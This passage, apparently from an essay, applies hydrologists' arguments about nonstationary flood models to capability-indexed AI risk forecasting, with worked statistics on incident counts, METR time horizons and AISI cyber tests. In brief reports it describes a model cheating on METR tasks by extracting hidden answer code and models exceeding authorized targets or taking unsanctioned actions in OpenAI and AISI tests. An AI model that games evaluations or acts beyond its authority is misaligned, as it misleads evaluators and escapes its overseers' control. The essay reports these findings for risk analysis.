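If a type of event has never happened, the data can't determine β. They can only set a loose upper limit on the rate. Four years without an event are compatible, at the 95% level, with a constant rate of up to 0.75 a year.

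### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the pace of the index. Suppose an analyst has eight quarters of data, during which the index rose 3.5 points a quarter, and wants the expected number of incidents when the index is 28 points above its last value. At 14 points a year, the index would reach that level in two years.

Assume that incidents are independent of each other. The number in a quarter then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, μ. The logarithm of such a count has a variance of about 1/μ. So the formula for a fitted line from the flood calculations still works, with 1/μ in place of σ² and index points in place of years. If the fitted β is close to zero, the estimate of ln λ at an index of C* has a variance of about

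(1/μ) · [1/n + (C* − C̄)²/S]

Here C̄ is the average index over the n quarters, and S is the same sum of squared distances as before, now in index points:

S = 3.5² · n(n² − 1)/12 = 514.5

The last quarter is 12.25 points above the average, so C* is 40.25 points above it. The expression in square brackets is then 0.125 + 3.149, or 3.27. Nearly all of this comes from the uncertainty in β.

With 20 incidents a quarter, the variance is 3.27/20 = 0.164 and the standard error is 0.40, so the 95% interval for the expected rate extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.40), or about 2.2, in either direction. With one severe incident a quarter, the standard error is 1.81 and the factor is about 35. If the best estimate were still one a quarter, the interval would run from one severe incident every nine years to one every two or three days.

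| | 20 incidents a quarter | 1 severe incident a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the record | 160 | 8 |
| 95% factor, constant rate | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 95% factor with the capability term, last quarter | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 95% factor with the capability term, 28 points later | 2.2 | 35 |
| Growth at which the term starts to pay | 15% a year | 85% a year |

The narrow intervals for a constant rate are only correct if the rate really is constant. The last row uses the break-even rule from the flood calculations, that the true slope must exceed its standard error. Here that means

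|β| > 1/√(μS)

For one severe incident a quarter, the threshold is 1/√514.5, or 0.044 per point. Over a year in which the index gains 14 points, this multiplies the rate by e^(0.044 × 14), or about 1.85. The capability term is therefore worth including only if severe incidents are increasing by more than about 85% a year. These figures are rough because there are so few incidents that about three of the eight quarters would have none.

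Ordinary incidents pass this test easily. The AI Incident Database recorded about 90 a quarter in 2025. At that count the threshold would be about 7% a year, and the counts have been growing by 55%. The main doubt is whether this growth has anything to do with capability. Some of the more serious categories may pass too. The *AI Hacking Incidents* site lists 13 attacks in 2025 in which AI did at least part of the work itself, and 79 in the first ten and a half months of 2026.

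More data would help a lot. If there were sixteen quarters of data, with one severe incident in each and the same steady rise in the index, the factor would fall from 35 to about 5.6 and the threshold from 85% to 24% a year.

The assumption that incidents are independent favors the capability term, however. Trout and his co-authors say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could cause many incidents at once. If this made the variance of the quarterly counts four times their mean, every standard error would double. The factor of 2.2 would become about 5, the factor of 35 about 1,200, and severe incidents would have to increase by about 240% a year before the capability term was worth including.

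## Whether the hydrologists' objections apply to AI risk models

Neither side of the dispute about floods wrote about AI, so applying their arguments to capability-indexed risk models is a matter of inference. AI researchers have published measurements of capability and formulas for harm, but nobody seems to have tested such a formula on unseen incidents, as Luke and colleagues tested flood trends on unseen floods. The two problems compare as follows:

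| | Floods on one river | Serious AI incidents | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of record | Often 30 to 100 years | About 15 quarters | Published data |
| Reason to expect change | Warmer air holds more water vapour | More capable systems can do more, but no tested law gives the rate of harm | Published models |
| Other explanations for a rise | Slow natural swings, changes in the watershed | Wider use, more reporting | Published data and inference |
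| Past level that might return | Plausible for many rivers | None | Inference |
| How long an estimate has to last | Decades, for a bridge or dam | Months, if someone revises it at each release | Inference |

### Short records and a blurred covariate

The objection to extra parameters applies more strongly to AI. Thirty annual maxima are few, but eight quarters with one severe incident each are worse, since they leave the projected rate uncertain by a factor of 35. A capability-indexed model also requires someone to measure capability, which is getting harder, whereas a flood model with a trend in time uses the year of each flood, which everyone agrees on.

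METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing on software work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if those runs are left out. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The lowest and highest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is about 20 months of progress at the average pace since 2023.

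Errors like this do less damage to β than one might expect. Random errors in a covariate shrink the fitted slope by the factor

variance of true C / (variance of true C + variance of the errors)

Over eight quarters, an index that rises 3.5 points a quarter has a variance of about 64. Measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points would make the estimate of β about 12% too small. Errors matter more at the end of the record, where the projection starts. If β is 0.05, overrating today's best model by 10 points raises the estimated rate of harm by 65%.

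### No tested law links capability to harm

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari want the function in a nonstationary model to be deduced. Serinaldi and colleagues would accept reasoning that shows a change exists and data that show its size. Reasoning can supply part of what an AI modeller needs. A system that can't carry out a certain attack can't cause the harm that attack would do, so capability limits what can go wrong, but it doesn't determine how often people will attempt an attack.

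Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. This formula is true by definition, just as a river's yearly flow is the sum of its daily flows, so the accuracy of the result depends on the values used. They describe all their values for cyberattacks as their own illustrative assumptions. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

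*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses estimates from human and simulated experts to link benchmark scores to risk in its nine cyber models. These estimates may be good, but nobody has checked them against later attacks. AI has no result comparable to the physical finding that air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming.

Even the sign of β can depend on what one measures. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in a different set of simulations GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI's test alone would suggest that misbehaviour falls with capability,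 and AISI's alone would suggest that it rises.

### Several things rise at once

In a flood record, a slow natural swing can look like a trend. For AI the more likely confusion is between causes that all grew over the same few years. Suppose that, each year, capability rises by g points, the logarithm of use rises by u, the logarithm of the share of incidents that people report rises by r, and better safeguards lower the logarithm of harm at a given capability by s. The logarithm of the reported count then rises each year by

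βg + u + r − s

Incident counts alone measure only the combined effect of capability, use and safeguards. With reported incidents growing 55% a year (0.44 in logarithms) and a capability index rising 14 points a year, β would be 0.031 if nothing else changed. If use also doubled every year, β would be −0.018. If safeguards then halved the harm at a given capability every year as well, β would be 0.031 again.

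Collecting data on use helps only to a limited extent, because use and capability rise together. If their correlation over the record is 0.98, including both in the model multiplies the standard error of β by 1/√(1 − 0.98²), or about five.

Comparing several models in the same month would be more informative, because journalists' interest in AI would be roughly the same for all of them. This would resemble the way hydrologists pool records from many gauges, but it would require counts of incidents and use for each model, which incident reports rarely contain. Researchers can also give the same simulated task to a weak model and a strong one, whereas hydrologists can't run such an experiment on the climate. This isolates the effect of capability on success, but not its effect on how often people attempt harm.

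### No normal level to return to

The objections discussed so far apply well to AI risk models, but the critics' alternative, a stationary model with persistence, does not. That model assumes that a river's floods vary around a long-run average, which is believable given records as long as the Nilometer's 849 years. The record for frontier AI covers less than four years, during which the best models kept improving, so there is no earlier average for harm to return to. An analyst also couldn't estimate a Hurst coefficient from 15 quarters of data, since even 200 observations aren't enough.

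Koutsoyiannis's argument for treating unpredictable change as stationary also depends on something pulling the process back towards a typical level, as evaporation and leaks do for a reservoir. Nothing similar reduces AI capability, since companies don't forget how to train a model and people keep the models they have downloaded. Better defences or new laws might well reduce harm, but not towards a level anyone could calculate from past data.

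The trend in capability is also much clearer than the trend in most flood records. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. That makes the growth rate more than nine standard errors from zero, whereas the slope on the Moose River was less than two. By the break-even rule for floods, a forecast of capability should include a trend. (The interval reflects the choice of test tasks, however, and not the chance that progress will speed up or slow down.)

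But a clear trend in capability does little for a forecast of harm. If β has a standard error of s₁ and the forecast rise in capability, D, has a standard error of s₂, the projected change in ln λ has a variance of

D²s₁² + β²s₂² + s₁²s₂²

Suppose β is 0.05 and D is 28 points with a standard error of 5. If there was one severe incident a quarter for eight quarters, the standard error of β would be 0.044, and the variance of βD would be about 1.63. Knowing the future capability score exactly would reduce that variance by only 7%.

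### A rate that jumped from zero

Dropping the capability term doesn't make the forecast reliable, because a constant rate can suddenly become wrong. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network. Both models completed it in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier the same year, never did. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows their capability, not the risk they pose in public use.

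Assuming a constant success rate can produce very poor forecasts, as results on an easier, 32-step AISI test show. According to figures collected by Anterola and colleagues, four models released between August 2024 and February 2026 made 45 attempts at the test and never finished it. An analyst who assumed a constant success rate would have concluded with 95% confidence that the rate was below 6.4%. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the test in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later evaluation it finished in 6 of 10. At a constant rate of 6.4%, the chance of six or more successes in 10 attempts is roughly 1 in 80,000.

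A model with a capability term would not have done much better, since a record of nothing but failures can't determine β. The number of steps completed was more useful. Suppose that every step is equally hard, with a chance of success p, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is p³², and the average number of steps completed is

p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

Working back from the average number of steps gives the following:

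| Average steps completed | Expected to finish | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (two models) | 8% | 0 of 25 |
| 16 (one model) | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| 22 (two models) | 46% | 8 of 20 |

Twice as many steps means about six times as many completions, so steady progress on the steps can look like a sudden jump in completions. The formula predicts about four completions in the first 35 attempts, but there were none, so the later steps were probably harder. Still, someone tracking the steps would have had some warning.

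Results on tests with graded difficulty support this reading. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest. These improvements are large, but no success rate jumped from near zero to near 100%. For severe incidents, near misses would be the equivalent of the completed steps, but AI has no widely used system for collecting them.

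### How forecasts of capability have turned out

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A close fit to past data proves little, but there is now some data that was not used in the fit to test the trend on. The table extends METR's trend from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. This is a rough check that METR did not make itself.

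| Model | 2025 trend | Measured horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.4 hours | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 5.6 hours | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 is METR's corrected estimate, taken from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Its interval comes from the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein called such measurements "extremely noisy", and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

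The trend forecast was too low each time, by a factor of two to three and a half, but a forecast that horizons would stay at one hour would have been too low by a factor of five to twelve. Extending a recent trend was the worst of four methods in Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis's rainfall test. For AI horizons, it clearly beat assuming no change, as one would expect when the growth is so large compared with the noise.

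But the rate of growth depends on which years the analyst uses, as with floods. In METR's update of January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, these rates would multiply the horizon by 13, 48 and 300. Changing the tasks and testing software also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Metavert reports that the doubling time since 2023 had barely changed by October 2026, at 129 days, but METR's fit left out the newest models.

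Other forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded the revised projection. *Think Fast*, which studies the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this model can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes.

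These misses aren't independent evidence, because the same burst of progress caused all of them. But they do show that a capability trend can underestimate change, whereas the hydrologists mostly worried about trends that exaggerate it. The misses also test only the forecast of C, so a modeller who had predicted all these horizons correctly would still not know β.

### Harm at a fixed capability

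The critics ought to like one feature of a capability-indexed model. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari say that science looks for properties that stay constant while other things change. For example, a moving body's position changes, but its velocity stays constant if no outside force acts on it. Under a constant force, its velocity changes too, but its acceleration stays constant. They likewise recommend converting nonstationary processes into stationary ones.

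In ln λ = ln E + α + βC, the date doesn't appear. The model assumes that a given amount of use, at a given capability, leads to the same expected harm in 2024 as in 2028. An analyst can therefore "stationarize" old incident counts, much as a hydrologist adjusts old floods for a new dam:

adjusted count = old count × (E now / E then) × e^(β(C now − C then))

Suppose there were 20 incidents in an earlier quarter, and use has since tripled and the index has risen 30 points. If β is 0.03, the equivalent count today is 20 × 3 × e^0.9, or about 148. This adjustment follows Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's advice about method, although they didn't have AI in mind. It doesn't satisfy their demand for deduction, because the invariant is only an assumption, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

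Companies strengthen safeguards when capability rises. For example, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that an upcoming model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. A fitted β includes the effect of past improvements in safeguards, so extrapolating from it assumes that safeguards will keep improving at the same pace.

Expected harm also depends on how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a factor that is 1 for a model the public can use through the company's servers, less for restricted access, and possibly more for open weights (model files that anyone can download and alter). On their assumptions, the added harm from a model with the cyber capability of Mythos Preview would stay below $1 billion a year only if its exposure were less than about 1.5% of that under public access. They call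 the figure illustrative, but it shows that release conditions could affect harm more than a difference of many points on an index.

Open-weight models are another reason that the harm from a given level of capability depends on the date. In tests that AISI ran in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed. When a company's model is the first to reach a certain score, the company can monitor everyone who uses it. Within a year or so, an open-weight model that nobody monitors may reach the same score. By then defenders will also have had time to use that capability to fix weaknesses, so the overall harm could be higher or lower.

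Equal benchmark scores can also correspond to different risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes combining a model's failure rate on a benchmark with an estimate of how common the requests it tests are in real use. For self-harm, Claude 3 Haiku's score of 97.8% and a prevalence of 5 in 10,000 give a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. If such requests were ten times as common among another product's users, the same score would mean a failure rate ten times as high. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks in the survey distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way.

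### An updated stationary model for AI

Luke and colleagues recommend an updated stationary model for altered watersheds, and a similar model could be used for AI risk. A modeller would estimate the rate of harm at today's capability, hold that rate constant, and refit the model at each major release. Nobody has tested this on AI incidents, so the only support for it comes from the flood results and some arithmetic.

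A risk estimate is much easier to replace than a bridge. If incidents grow by 55% a year and the modeller refits the estimate every quarter, it will be at most about 10% too low before each refit. That error is much smaller than the other uncertainties. Even at today's capability, with one severe incident a quarter, the 95% interval extends by a factor of 3.5 in either direction.

Counts of severe incidents reveal a change in the rate too slowly. If the rate doubled from one a quarter to two, a statistical test at the 5% level would need about nine quarters of data to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, even if the modeller knew the old rate exactly. By then companies would have released many new AI models. Refitting the risk model therefore has to rely mainly on tests of AI models before or soon after release, with incident counts as a slower check.

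Anterola and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for cyber risk. A company must strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of finishing AISI's 32-step test is distinguishable from zero, when tested with a fixed computing budget and a number of trials set in advance. The rule doesn't require any estimate of β or of damage in dollars. They want the lower confidence limit to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the rule, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success raises the limit above zero. This may be acceptable for a warning, but estimating the size of the risk would take more trials, since 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

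Evaluators who test models with safeguards switched off should also test them with safeguards on, because the difference helps show how much the safeguards contribute. Testing also has to keep up with releases. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and its list of updates up to May 2026 included no time horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5.

Some decisions have to be made before the next refit, because passing a law or replacing vulnerable equipment in a power grid may take years. Holding capability at today's level for these decisions would repeat the mistake of forecasting a one-hour horizon. It makes more sense to extend the capability trend, with a wide range, and to treat β as unknown. If the index rises by 28 points, harm per use would stay the same with a β of zero, rise to 2.3 times its current level with 0.03, and rise to 5.4 times with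 0.06. A planner can check whether a policy would be adequate in each case without estimating how likely that case is, as an engineer does when checking a spillway against an extreme flood.

The spread of today's frontier capability to open-weight models is easier to anticipate than other changes, because it requires no new advance at the frontier. If open-weight models continue to follow the leading ones by some months, that capability will become available without its present safeguards. A planner could treat this like a reservoir already under construction, though the date is less certain. AISI warns that the gap it measured between open and leading models doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
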